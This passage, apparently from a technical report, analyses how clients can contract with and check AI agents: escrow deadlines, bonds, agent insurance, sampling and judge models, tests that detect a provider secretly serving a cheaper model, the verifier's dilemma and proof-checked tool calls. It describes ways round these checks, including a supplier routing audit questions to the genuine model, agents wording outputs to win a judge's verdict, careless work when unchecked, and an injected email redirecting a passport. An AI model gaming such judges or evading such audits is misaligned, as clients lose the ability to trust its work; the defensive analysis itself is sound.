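where t_issue is that deadline, t_h is when the escrow expires, t_e is when the reservation expires, and M and δ are safety margins. If the reservation lasts until 21:05 and δ is five minutes, the escrow can last until 21:00. With M at 30 minutes, the platform must give the instruction before 20:30.

If the payment still comes too late, the platform pays the seller from its own pool. Since the platform runs the system and chooses the margin, bearing this loss gives it a reason to choose a sufficient one. A platform using ERC-8183 could similarly promise to pay a provider who did good work but whose job expired before the evaluator finished. It would need to limit its total exposure, because one offline evaluator could cause many losses at once.

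An insurance scheme can compensate the client without handing over the provider's whole bond. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a provider registers a promise that software can check against the agent's activity log. For example, an email assistant might promise to write only to people on an approved list. The provider states the payout for a violation and deposits a reserve of at least that amount. To make a claim, the client must also post a bond. A verifier then checks that the log matches fingerprints recorded earlier before checking whether the agent broke the promise.

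This works more like a funded warranty than ordinary insurance, because the money comes from the provider's reserve instead of a pool of premiums. The minimum reserve covers only one payout, so if the table provider promised each client $60 and deposited $60, two failures on the same afternoon could leave one client with nothing. The scheme also needs a promise that can be checked against a log. A log could show that the extraction agent never opened a source page, but not whether a translation was good.

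An ordinary insurer could spread such losses over many providers and let small ones pay a premium instead of posting a bond. With q at 0.25 and r at 0.05, a careful extraction agent forfeits its $30 bond on one job in twenty, so covering it would cost about $1.50 per job before the insurer's expenses. But if the insurer paid the whole bond and never raised the premium, the agent would risk only its fee and have no reason to take care. The insurer therefore has to recover the $30 from the agent's owner or raise careless owners' later premiums enough to have the same effect.

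## Checking what was delivered

Escrow and bonds work only if someone can tell good work from bad. For the product table, the evaluator may have to check whether the provider did the work as promised, whether the table is correct, or both. Proof that the promised model ran doesn't show that the prices are correct, because a strong model can still misread a catalogue. And if the prices are correct, the table is just as useful to the client even if a cheaper model made it. The client should therefore check the result where it can, and check the process mainly where the result is hard to judge.

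| Method | What a pass establishes | Suitable use | Added cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | The table meets the tested conditions | Row count, empty fields | Almost none, seconds |
| Repeating a sample | The share of errors is probably low | Prices | About $1.80 and 12 minutes for 100 rows |
| Judging model | Another model found the work acceptable | Translation | Usually cents, seconds to minutes |
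| Attested hardware | A stated program and model ran | A promised choice of model | 3–15% lower output speed in one test |
| Cryptographic proof | A stated calculation ran correctly | Small, fixed calculations | Very high for large models |
| Formal proof | An action or result meets a precise condition | Budgets, permissions, release of payment | The work of finding the proof |

### Proving the time of delivery

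The provider can prove that the table existed by a certain time by publishing its hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing a single price changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. If the provider records the hash on a blockchain at 17:50, anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that this table existed by then. A timestamping service can instead sign the hash and the time, but then both parties have to trust the service's clock.

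A hash alone doesn't prove delivery, since the provider could publish the hash at 17:50 and withhold the file until 20:00. Under the order, the table should count as submitted only when the evaluator or a storage service holds a file that matches the hash and has signed a receipt for it. Whoever signs should be independent of the client, which could otherwise refuse to sign and then complain that the table was late.

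A Merkle tree lets the provider commit to every row without revealing the whole table. As Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) explain in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, software hashes each piece of data, then hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. To prove that a row belongs to the table, the provider reveals the row and the neighbouring hash at each level, about ten hashes for 1,000 rows. If the evaluator chooses 100 random rows after the provider has published the root, the provider can't correct those rows before revealing them. The provider can keep the other 900 rows until the client pays.

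### Tests and samples

A script can check for missing rows and empty fields in seconds, and both parties get the same result when they run it. But it doesn't check whether the values are correct, so a complete table of 1,000 invented prices would pass.

Checking every price against its source would cost about as much as the extraction itself. Careful extraction costs $18 for 1,000 records, so repeating it for a sample of 100 should cost about $1.80. If the full job takes two hours, the sample takes about 12 minutes.

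If a share p of the records is wrong, n random checks find at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the client orders a larger table of 10,000 records and 2% of them are wrong. Fifty checks will find at least one error about 64% of the time, and 150 checks about 95% of the time. The size of the table hardly matters, since 150 checks on a table of 1,000 records with the same error rate would find an error about 96% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding an error, the evaluator needs roughly 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of records that are wrong, or 600 checks if p is 0.5%. If only one of the 10,000 records contains a disastrous error, 150 checks will miss it 98.5% of the time, so the client should separately check the records that could do the most harm, such as the most expensive products.

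The evaluator can accept the table despite one error, because the order requires only 98 of 100 sampled prices to match. The next table shows how often the evaluator would refuse work under this rule and under a more lenient one.

| Share of prices that are wrong | Refused if 98 of 100 must match | Refused if 95 of 100 must match |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 32% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 88% | 38% |
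| 10% | 99.8% | 94% |

A provider that gets exactly 98% of its prices right would fail the order's test about a third of the time. With a pass mark of 95, it would rarely fail, while a careless provider that gets 10% wrong would still fail 94% of the time. The parties should therefore set the pass mark somewhat below the accuracy they expect from careful work.

When the evaluator repeats work with a language model, it has to compare facts instead of exact wording, because two correct runs will still produce the same price but will rarely word a translation identically. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly, even with random word choice turned off.

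### Language models as judges

A judging model reads each translation next to its source and decides whether it is acceptable. It is fast and cheap, but most of its flags may be wrong if bad translations are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad translations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If 20 of the 1,000 translations are bad, it flags 18 of them along with 98 good ones, so only about 16% of the flagged translations are actually bad. A flag on a single row should therefore lead to a closer check instead of a refusal.

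Judges also tend to accept mistakes they would make themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models. If the provider's model reads the German price "1.299 €" as a little over one euro, a judge that reads it the same way will approve the row.

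Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and estimate that the panel gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This agrees with a standard formula for the effective number of judges,

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, even an unlimited panel would be worth fewer than five independent judges. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors. The most accurate judges shared even more of their errors, including judges from different companies.

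A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they reasoned at high effort. Using each vendor's higher tier didn't remove the overlap.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. The client could have a person verify 50 translations and test the candidate judges on them before signing the order. The parties should also use these examples to choose the voting rule, because the best rule depends on whether most judges share an error or only a few do.

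### Detecting a cheaper model

When the result is hard to judge, a client may at least want to know that the promised model did the work. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 model offerings from three popular services, 11 failed a test that compares answers with the promised model's known fingerprint. Another three deviated substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time through Google's own service and about 37% of the time through the resellers. Three services are too few to represent the whole market, and a fingerprint is strong evidence rather than proof. A service could also switch models after passing the test.

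Subtle substitutions are much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues tested quantized models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory and computation. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of outputs did better on larger models, but it could no longer reliably detect the substitution when the provider used the quantized version for only 20% of requests. Asking a model for its name doesn't help, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one. But the quantized models' benchmark scores were generally close to the originals', so a client that misses this kind of substitution may not lose much.

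Newer tests detect a complete change of model reliably and cheaply. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on models' tendency to favour certain answers when asked to choose at random from a list of numbers, letters or colours. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the distribution of answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the genuine model. For four models examined in detail, it was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. In simulations where a service mixed two models equally, the same number of requests was enough to estimate each model's share with a typical error of about six percentage points.

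The test also raises an alarm when only the settings have changed. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after a large change to its instructions, although the model was the same. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) is more selective. It flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small changes in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. But it also flagged 61% of changes in the same model's reasoning effort. A client might want to know about lower reasoning effort too, but it can't determine from a flag alone which change took place.

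These tests work better for a company that buys direct access to a model than for a client that hires an agent. The extraction agent adds its own instructions to what it sends its model, so the main provider can't question the model directly and compare the answers. The agent's owner could use the test on its own model supplier. But a dishonest supplier might recognise the five questions and send them to the genuine model, a problem that Miao and colleagues leave for later work.

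### Attested hardware and cryptographic proof

A provider can prove which model it runs by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. The hardware computes a hash of the software and model inside and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The client compares this hash with the published hash of the promised model, so it has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider.

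Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. The first word took 9% longer to appear with a single request and 16% longer with 64 at once. Output per second fell by 15% with a single request and 3% with 64. The slowdown is modest, but the provider must choose to use such hardware and let others inspect enough of its software to verify the hash. An extraction agent that rents its model from a company without this service cannot give its client this kind of evidence.

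A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model or the input, and it needs no special hardware. Proofs for large models still require substantial extra computation, so the method suits small calculations, such as converting the table's prices into dollars.

Another approach is to prove a calculation only if somebody disputes it. In TrueBit, a system designed by Teutsch and Reitwießner, the provider publishes hashes of the program's state at several points. A challenger that has run the same program names the first hash that differs from its own. The two repeat this within the disputed interval until a single step remains, which the blockchain can execute itself. With ten checkpoints in each round, nine rounds narrow a billion steps to one. The method requires both parties to get identical results from the same program. It would work for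 the provider's merging script, but hardly for the extraction, because language models give slightly different outputs on different systems.

### Why a checker may not check

Somebody has to carry out each of these methods. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) described the "verifier's dilemma" in cryptocurrencies, where the computers that add new transactions are also supposed to verify those added by others. They earn nothing for verifying, and it slows them down in the race for the next reward, so they can earn more by accepting transactions unchecked.

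A hired evaluator has the same problem. Suppose checking a table costs it $2, and it earns $20 for each bad table it exposes. Checking pays only if at least 10% of tables are bad. If 1% are bad, the reward has to be at least $200. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that any fixed reward becomes too small once cheating is rare enough.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) shows that if the evaluator reports only "success" or "fail", no payment scheme can produce a stable outcome in which the provider always works honestly and the evaluator always checks. As with the main provider's own inspections, checking is no longer worthwhile once the work is honest.

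The extraction agent and the evaluator may instead settle into a mixture, in which the agent is sometimes careless and the evaluator checks only some jobs. With a perfect check and its $30 fee at stake, the agent does equally well being careful or careless if the evaluator checks 40% of jobs. The evaluator does equally well checking or not if the agent is careless on 10% of jobs. If a bond doubled the agent's possible loss to $60, the evaluator would check only 20% of jobs, and the agent would still be careless on 10%. For a larger penalty to reduce carelessness, there must therefore be a separate guarantee that somebody checks. A client that checks its own orders has a stronger reason to check, because it bears the loss from a bad table.

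Hiring more evaluators doesn't solve the problem, because each has the same reason to skip the work. *Flow* (2019), a blockchain design, instead requires checkers to prove that they did the computation. For the table, the client could give the evaluator the source links without the provider's prices and ask it to submit the prices it finds.

TrueBit deliberately introduces errors to give checkers a reason to look for them. Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that a checker paid a flat fee can collect it without checking, and that a checker paid only for finding errors has no reason to check work it expects to be correct. TrueBit therefore forces providers to submit a wrong answer about once in every 1,000 tasks and pays a jackpot to a checker that reports it. The jackpot has to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing, so a $2 check requires a jackpot of at least $2,000. The estimated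 charge for verification is 5 to 50 times the cost of the task.

A client can plant errors in a table with much less work. It could change ten prices in the 100 sampled rows before sending the rows to the evaluator, and leave out the hashes that would expose the changes. An evaluator that checks only half of the rows has less than a one in a thousand chance of finding all ten. The parties can also use the share it finds to estimate its detection probability, which they need to set a bond. The client should record a hash of the planted changes beforehand, so that it can't later blame the provider for them or pass off real errors as planted ones.

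Like PACT, *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) pairs rewards for exposing errors with penalties for false alarms. A program on the blockchain enforces both, based on a public record of the dispute. *It Takes Two* proposes peer prediction, which pays checkers according to how their reports compare with others' reports and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. But if the checkers are language models, this could also reward them for making the same mistake.

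### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Most of these methods detect a breach after it has happened. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes preventing some breaches by requiring an agent to prove that each action is permissible before taking it.

The provider's agent runs inside an isolated environment called an "Airlock". Both parties can inspect the Airlock's software, and they verify the running copy through attested hardware. The Airlock holds the escrow and gives the agent access only to the tools in the contract. Each tool call must include a mathematical proof that the contract's constraints will hold. A small program checks the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. If the proof is correct, the Airlock performs the call. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent can revise the proof or try something else.

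For a tool T with input i, used when the system is in state s, the central condition is

C(s′) holds for every s′ such that D_T(i, s, s′).

C represents the constraints, and D_T describes every state that could occur during the call, including partial results and outside changes. The agent may see only part of the current state, so its proof has to cover every possibility consistent with what it sees. If a travel budget is €2,000 and the agent has already committed €1,200, it can't book a hotel that might charge €900, because there is no valid proof that the total will stay within budget.

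In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate, and requires hotels to have a rating of at least 7. The agency's agent first tries to book a partner hotel that pays commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so the Airlock blocks the booking. The rating is then found to be 5, and asking again returns the same recorded answer. The agent then receives an email telling it to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the agent can prove that the trip is booked and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the agency €300 from escrow without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back.

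Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent does. They also prove that payment begins only if the goal has been met, and that payment or termination begins by the deadline. The proofs don't guarantee that the agent will finish the work or that an outside bank will complete a transfer.

These results hold even if the agent can't be trusted, provided the proof checker and the Airlock work correctly. The tool descriptions must also cover everything the tools can do, and the records must match the outside world. A hotel's confirmation proves that the hotel accepted a booking, but not that it still holds the room. The contract must also express what the parties want. If it requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, an agent could satisfy every clause and deliver a useless trip.

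An "expert" decides questions of quality. The expert is a procedure that the parties fix at signing, such as a particular model with a particular prompt or a human reviewer, and the contract treats its verdict as the truth. For the product table, the goal could be to pass the order's acceptance test, with the named translation judge as the expert. The provider could then prove at 17:50 that the table has passed and collect its $100. But if the procedure for checking prices also reads "1.299 €" as a little over one euro, the proof will be valid even though the price is wrong. A provider could also word its translations to get a better verdict from the judge, so the parties should test the judge on difficult cases and limit repeated attempts.

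Under this method, an agent can also go unpaid for good work if it can't find a proof before the deadline. Existing software can handle routine arithmetic, and reusable proofs for common tools should help with the rest. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs in time or what finding them costs. Their design covers only one agent under one contract, so it doesn't yet extend to the provider's contracts with its two subcontractors.

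## How delays and errors spread along a chain, and how to contain them

The provider can deliver the product table only if extraction, translation and merging all succeed. If each stage succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all three succeed with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. For n stages that each succeed with probability p, the probability is pⁿ, so a chain of ten stages at 95% each succeeds about 60% of the time. To promise a success rate of P for the whole chain, the provider needs a rate of P^(1/n) from each stage. A 95% promise requires 98.3% from each of three stages, or 99.5% from each of ten.

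This calculation overstates the risk of failure if someone can repair failures in time. Suppose a check after each stage finds 80% of failures, and the agent fixes 90% of those before they delay anything. Each stage's failure rate falls from 5% to 1.4%, and the chain succeeds about 96% of the time. The calculation also overstates the risk of missing a deadline, because a stage that finishes early can make up for one that finishes late.

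The chain's estimated success rate is too high if errors go unnoticed. If the extraction agent has a recorded success rate of 95% but does good work only 80% of the time, because some careless jobs were never caught, the chain does good work 72% of the time, not the 86% calculated from the records. A provider may also have measured each stage on clean inputs, and an agent will probably do worse on damaged ones.

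Shared causes of failure can make a chain more or less reliable. If a single outage causes every failure, the three stages fail together and the chain succeeds 95% of the time instead of 86%. But the repair calculation assumes that the checker doesn't fail along with the agent it checks, and a shared cause can disable both. A shared cause can also make many orders fail at once. A provider with 20 orders that each have a 5% chance of failing will average one failure either way. There is only a 0.3% chance that five or more will fail if the failures are independent, but a 5% chance that all 20 will fail if they have the same cause.

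### How runtimes combine

When stages run in sequence, their average runtimes add up. Suppose extraction takes 120 minutes on average, translation 50 and merging 30, with standard deviations of 60, 24 and 18 minutes. The average total is 200 minutes. If the runtimes are independent, their variances also add, so the standard deviation of the total is √(60² + 24² + 18²), or about 67 minutes. If the total follows a bell curve, its 95th percentile is 200 + 1.645 × 67 = 310 minutes, which matches the provider's log.

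If a slow model service holds up all three stages at once, fast stages no longer offset slow ones. In the extreme case where the runtimes rise and fall together, the standard deviations add up to 102 minutes and the 95th percentile is 368 minutes. The table would then have a 95% chance of being ready by 18:38 instead of 17:40.

A step that combines the results of parallel branches has to wait for the slowest branch. The provider could divide the sources among four extraction agents that each need 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If their runtimes are independent, the slowest takes about 45 minutes on average, so four agents are less than three times as fast as one. And if each agent has a 95% chance of finishing by a given time, the chance that all four finish by then is only 81%. The provider can reduce the waiting by sending each batch of records to the translation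 agent as soon as it arrives.

### When an error changes form

An agent can easily tell when the stage before it is late, but it may not notice a wrong price. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied how errors travel through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for internal consistency. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer had no source documents. After the first stage, they planted 346 errors across 140 questions by changing money amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

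In one illustration, the researcher gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer approves the analysis. The error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure and then a narrative, and ends up "invisible".

Singh and Pawar looked for the planted errors after every stage, using both a GPT-4o judge without access to the sources and a program that compared figures with known correct values.

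| After this agent | Errors the judge found | Errors the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72% | 92% |
| Analyst | 60% | 73% |
| Writer | 53% | 65% |
| Reviewer | 51% | 67% |

In the final report, 23.7% of the errors were missed by both instruments, although at least one instrument had found each of them earlier. A better judge finds more errors but still misses some. At the first stage, where detection is easiest, the best model tested found 87% of the errors and the worst found 51%. All the models had more trouble with money amounts than with percentages, because a cost that is off by 13% can still look plausible.

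Another experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as all four agents, compared checking once at the end with checking at every handoff. A program did the checks by matching figures against reference values.

| Checks | Planted errors that survived | Reports without planted errors | Internal consistency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
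| At every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

The comparison exaggerates how much timing matters. The check at the end could only report errors, while the checks at the handoffs also gave the next agent the correct figure to use. A client that finds an error at the end can normally send the work back. The checks also relied on known right answers, which a client ordering new work does not have.

Singh and Pawar's mathematical model also multiplies rates that shouldn't be multiplied. They report that the three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of errors, and multiply these rates to predict that 10.6% survive all three. But each rate is a share of all the planted errors, including those that earlier checks had removed. Only 24.6% of the errors were still in the text when the third check ran, and it found roughly 43% of them, compared with about 78% for the first check and 74% for the second.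 Errors do become harder to find as they change form, but by less than the 89.3% figure suggests.

### When later agents correct errors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors decreased along a chain. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each answer received an error score from 0 to 1, based on how well reference facts and a judging model supported its claims. The average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

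When the researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next, they classed 35% as corrected errors, 19% as weakened errors, 21% as errors that persisted and 7% as errors that got worse. Agents deleted another 11% of claims and introduced errors into 4% that had been correct. This helps explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the error score improved, since an agent can lower its error score by leaving things out.

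Some of the improvement may come from the order of the models. The average score of all first agents is identical to GPT-5.3's average to six decimal places, and the final score of the three-agent chains is identical to Llama 3 70B's. So GPT-5.3 apparently always went first in the main experiment and Llama always third, and the final score could be lower simply because Llama scores lower. A separate comparison of six orders suggests that some correction is real. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, better than the 0.418 it scored when it answered first. Chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271.

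The two studies disagree mainly because the later agents in each received different information. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, and could draw on its own knowledge of photosynthesis. Singh and Pawar's agents received only the previous agent's text, and they could not reliably know from training that a company's costs were $63.1 billion. They also had to turn the text into something else, instead of improving an answer to the same question.

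The product table is more like the financial reports, since the translation agent can't know what a product should cost. But every row keeps its source link, so anyone later in the chain can look up the price. Singh and Pawar suggest that structured handoffs like this might prevent much of the problem, though they did not test them.

### Good form, bad evidence

An agent's output can follow the required format even when the information behind it is damaged. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, gave 60 cases based on consumer complaints to the model GLM-5.2. Each case came in four versions: one clean, one compressed with detail lost, one with missing parts and one with conflicting information. The model handled every version in three stages: a decision, an audit of the decision, and an escalation meant to fix any problem.

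Depending on the stage, 42–52% of outputs had the required format when the evidence was clean. That share was higher at every stage when the evidence was damaged, between 53% and 88%, but success by Rahman's measure fell from 42–52% to zero for all three kinds of damage. The audit detected the damage in all 141 of its correctly formatted outputs, but the escalation stage recovered none of 112 cases.

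These zeros overstate the harm. An output counted as a success only if the model itself judged the case valid, so a stage that rightly refused to rely on bad evidence counted as a failure. The clean baseline was also so poor that the results give little support to a general claim that damage improves formatting. The result on recovery is more useful for a delivery chain, because an agent that notices missing records can't replace them without access to the source or a way to send the job back. The translation agent therefore needs permission to return a batch to the extraction agent, and the provider needs to allow time for that in the schedule.

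### Whether to divide the work at all

The provider could also shorten the chain. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and structure, under matched computing budgets. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and software joined their outputs. In centralised teams, one agent assigned and reviewed the work. In decentralised teams, the agents debated. Hybrid teams had both a central agent and debate.

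The study's "error amplification" figures, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams, measure the additional computation that coordination failures caused, not how often tasks failed. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Error amplification had no significant relationship with performance once a statistical model accounted for efficiency and other features of the teams.

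The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 0.631 and single agents 0.349, because different agents could study filings, news and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every type of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. A single agent made one item in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one search and every agent could already see the inventory.

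Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones exceed that success rate on many more kinds of task. None of the teams was a simple chain, so the study provides little evidence about how an error travels from one agent to the next. Its results still suggest that the provider should divide extraction by source, where the parts are independent, and hire a separate translation agent only if it translates clearly better or more cheaply than the extraction agent.

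### Why agents accept bad inputs

A wrong price arrives in the same format as a right one, usually without a confidence level or any sign of who has checked it. If the translation agent is instructed only to translate, it isn't expected to question the price. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways errors can spread or go unnoticed even when one organisation controls all the agents. In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's erratic mistakes spread through the others and grow stronger. Conformity bias leads agents to reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Agents may also make false assumptions about what other agents know. For example, the translation agent might treat the prices as verified, while the extraction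 agent leaves verification to the evaluator.

Asking each agent for a confidence level helps little if the agents are overconfident. Reid and colleagues (2026) add that interactions between organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. For example, a provider can check the records it receives from another organisation's extraction agent, but it can't change that agent's instructions.

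A shared model makes such failures happen together. The 2025 report calls this monoculture collapse, in which agents that run on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. An extraction agent, its backup and the judge that checks them may all misread the same price if they run on the same model. This can happen even when the agents come from different companies, since those companies may all rent the same model. The provider should ask its subcontractors which models they use and pick a checker that runs on a different one, which makes shared errors less likely but still possible. Agents that rely on the same source site or cloud service can also fail together.

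### Checks between stages

A check is most useful just before the work changes into a form that is harder to check. In Singh and Pawar's chain, the check after the researcher caught 75.4% of the errors, and the two later checks together caught another 1.5%. For the table, this means comparing prices with their sources before anyone converts currencies or merges files.

An early check also saves money and time. Suppose extraction goes wrong on one order in ten, and checking a sample of 100 records costs $1.80 and catches the problem nine times out of ten. By stopping before it spends $40 on translation and merging, the provider saves an average of $3.60 per order. On a typical day, extraction ends at 14:30 and the check at 14:42. Even if the provider has to extract all the records again, the table is ready at about 18:02. If it makes the same check only after merging, it learns of the problem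 at 16:02 and finishes at 19:22.

Finding an error is not enough if the correction gets lost. For about a third of the errors that the handoff checks caught, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but did not use the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar recommend putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input. If the provider doesn't have the correct value, it should return the affected rows to the extraction agent.

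The provider can avoid the 12-minute wait by checking while the next stage runs. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that does this and saves each agent's starting state. If the monitor finds a serious error, the system reruns the agent from that state, with the failed output and a diagnosis added to its instructions. The monitor uses a different kind of model from the agent, and each error gets only one round of correction, so the two can't go back and forth indefinitely. The system improved performance by an average of 6.5% on tests that included mathematics, general knowledge and programming. For the table, a failed check would waste 12 minutes of translation, worth about $5, which is a small loss if failures are rare.

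Each added check can reject good work. Three checks that each wrongly reject 5% of good work will stop a chain with no errors about 14% of the time. The provider should therefore use strict checks only where an error would do serious damage or be hard to find later.

### One time reserve for the whole chain

*Proactive Algorithms for Job Shop Scheduling with Probabilistic Durations* (2011), a paper on planning with uncertain runtimes, describes schedules that include extra time to absorb overruns or repeat a failed process. This makes the schedule longer, and it is difficult to place the extra time where it protects the most.

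A single time reserve for the whole chain protects the deadline better than a separate reserve for each stage. If the provider gives every stage enough time to finish in 95% of cases, it has to allow 219 minutes for extraction, 90 for translation and 60 for merging. The total is about 368 minutes, but the deadline is 330 minutes after the inputs arrive, so the provider would have to refuse the order. With a shared reserve, 310 minutes are enough for the whole chain to finish in 95% of cases. Separate reserves waste time because all three stages rarely run late on the same day. The stages would all stay within their own limits only 86% of the time, but their total would stay within 368 minutes more than 99% of the time.

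The shared reserve works only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends. If the translation agent is booked for 16:09 and can't start earlier, the provider gains nothing when extraction ends at 14:00. Subcontractors may also use up any spare time they are told about. The provider can keep the reserve to itself by giving the extraction agent a target of 14:30 and charging for lateness only from 15:30.

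### Progress reports and cut-off points

A progress report should count something the provider can verify, such as the records delivered so far, because agents are poor judges of how much work remains. Suppose the extraction agent has delivered 400 of the 1,000 records by 14:30. At that rate it will finish at 17:30, and the table will be ready at about 18:50. If the provider hires a second agent of the same speed and gives it half the remaining records, extraction ends at 16:00 and the table is ready at about 17:20. The rate is only a guide, since the agent may have left the hardest sources until last.

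A lack of records also signals a likely delay. With the runtimes above, the chance of missing the 18:00 deadline is about 3% when the work starts. It rises to 16% if no records have arrived by 15:30, and to about a third if none have arrived by 16:00. An order can require a warning at one of these points.

Hiring a replacement helps only if it can still finish in time, so the provider should work out the last useful moment before the job starts:

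cut-off = deadline − time for the later stages − time for the replacement.

Translation and merging take at most 129 minutes in 95% of cases, so the records have to arrive by 15:51. If a fast replacement needs an hour, the provider must hire it by 14:51. The first agent is often still on course at that point, since extraction takes longer than 141 minutes on more than a third of days. If the provider waits until it is certain that the first agent will be late, it will miss the cut-off. Hiring a replacement later may still be worthwhile if it shortens the delay enough to cover its fee.

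### Backup providers

Suppose an extraction agent succeeds 90% of the time. If the provider hires two such agents and their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time, so at least one succeeds 99% of the time.

Now suppose that half of the risk is common to both. A shared cause, such as an outage at a source site, stops both agents 5% of the time. For each agent still to fail 10% of the time overall, its own problems must stop it in 5.3% of the remaining cases. At least one agent then succeeds with probability

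0.95 × (1 − 0.053²) ≈ 94.7%.

A third agent would raise this only to just under 95%, the limit that the shared cause sets. A backup that uses a different model and different sources would help the provider more than a third copy of the same agent.

Both calculations assume that the provider can tell which result is good. Two sets of records help, because the provider can compare them and look up only the prices that differ. But if both agents misread a price in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the error.

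Running the backup agent from the start adds $30 to the cost, which is the provider's entire profit on the order. If extraction fails, the provider loses the $100 price and owes a $60 exit fee, but saves $40 on later work, so it is $120 worse off. An independent backup avoids this loss on 9% of orders, for an average benefit of $10.80 per order. The average benefit is $5.70 if the backup shares half the risk, so neither kind is worth $30. If the provider instead hires the backup only after the first agent has failed, the average cost is $3 and both kinds are worthwhile, provided there is still time.

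*Algorithms and mechanisms for procuring services with uncertain durations using redundancy* (Stein, Gerding and colleagues, 2011) shows how to combine these two approaches when a task has a strict deadline. Its algorithm decides which providers to hire and when, weighing each one's cost against how much it improves the chance of finishing on time. If the deadline is distant, a client might start with a cheap, unreliable provider and add a more expensive, more reliable one only if the task is still unfinished later. If the task is urgent, hiring several cheap providers at once may be better than hiring a single expensive one.

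In simulations, the algorithm did up to 130% better than methods without backups. In some settings it gained more than 27% on average even when the providers' runtimes were perfectly correlated, because a difficult job can slow down every provider and still take a fast one less time than a slow one. Finding the best plan is practical with dozens of providers, and a simpler method finds a plan nearly as good with hundreds or thousands.

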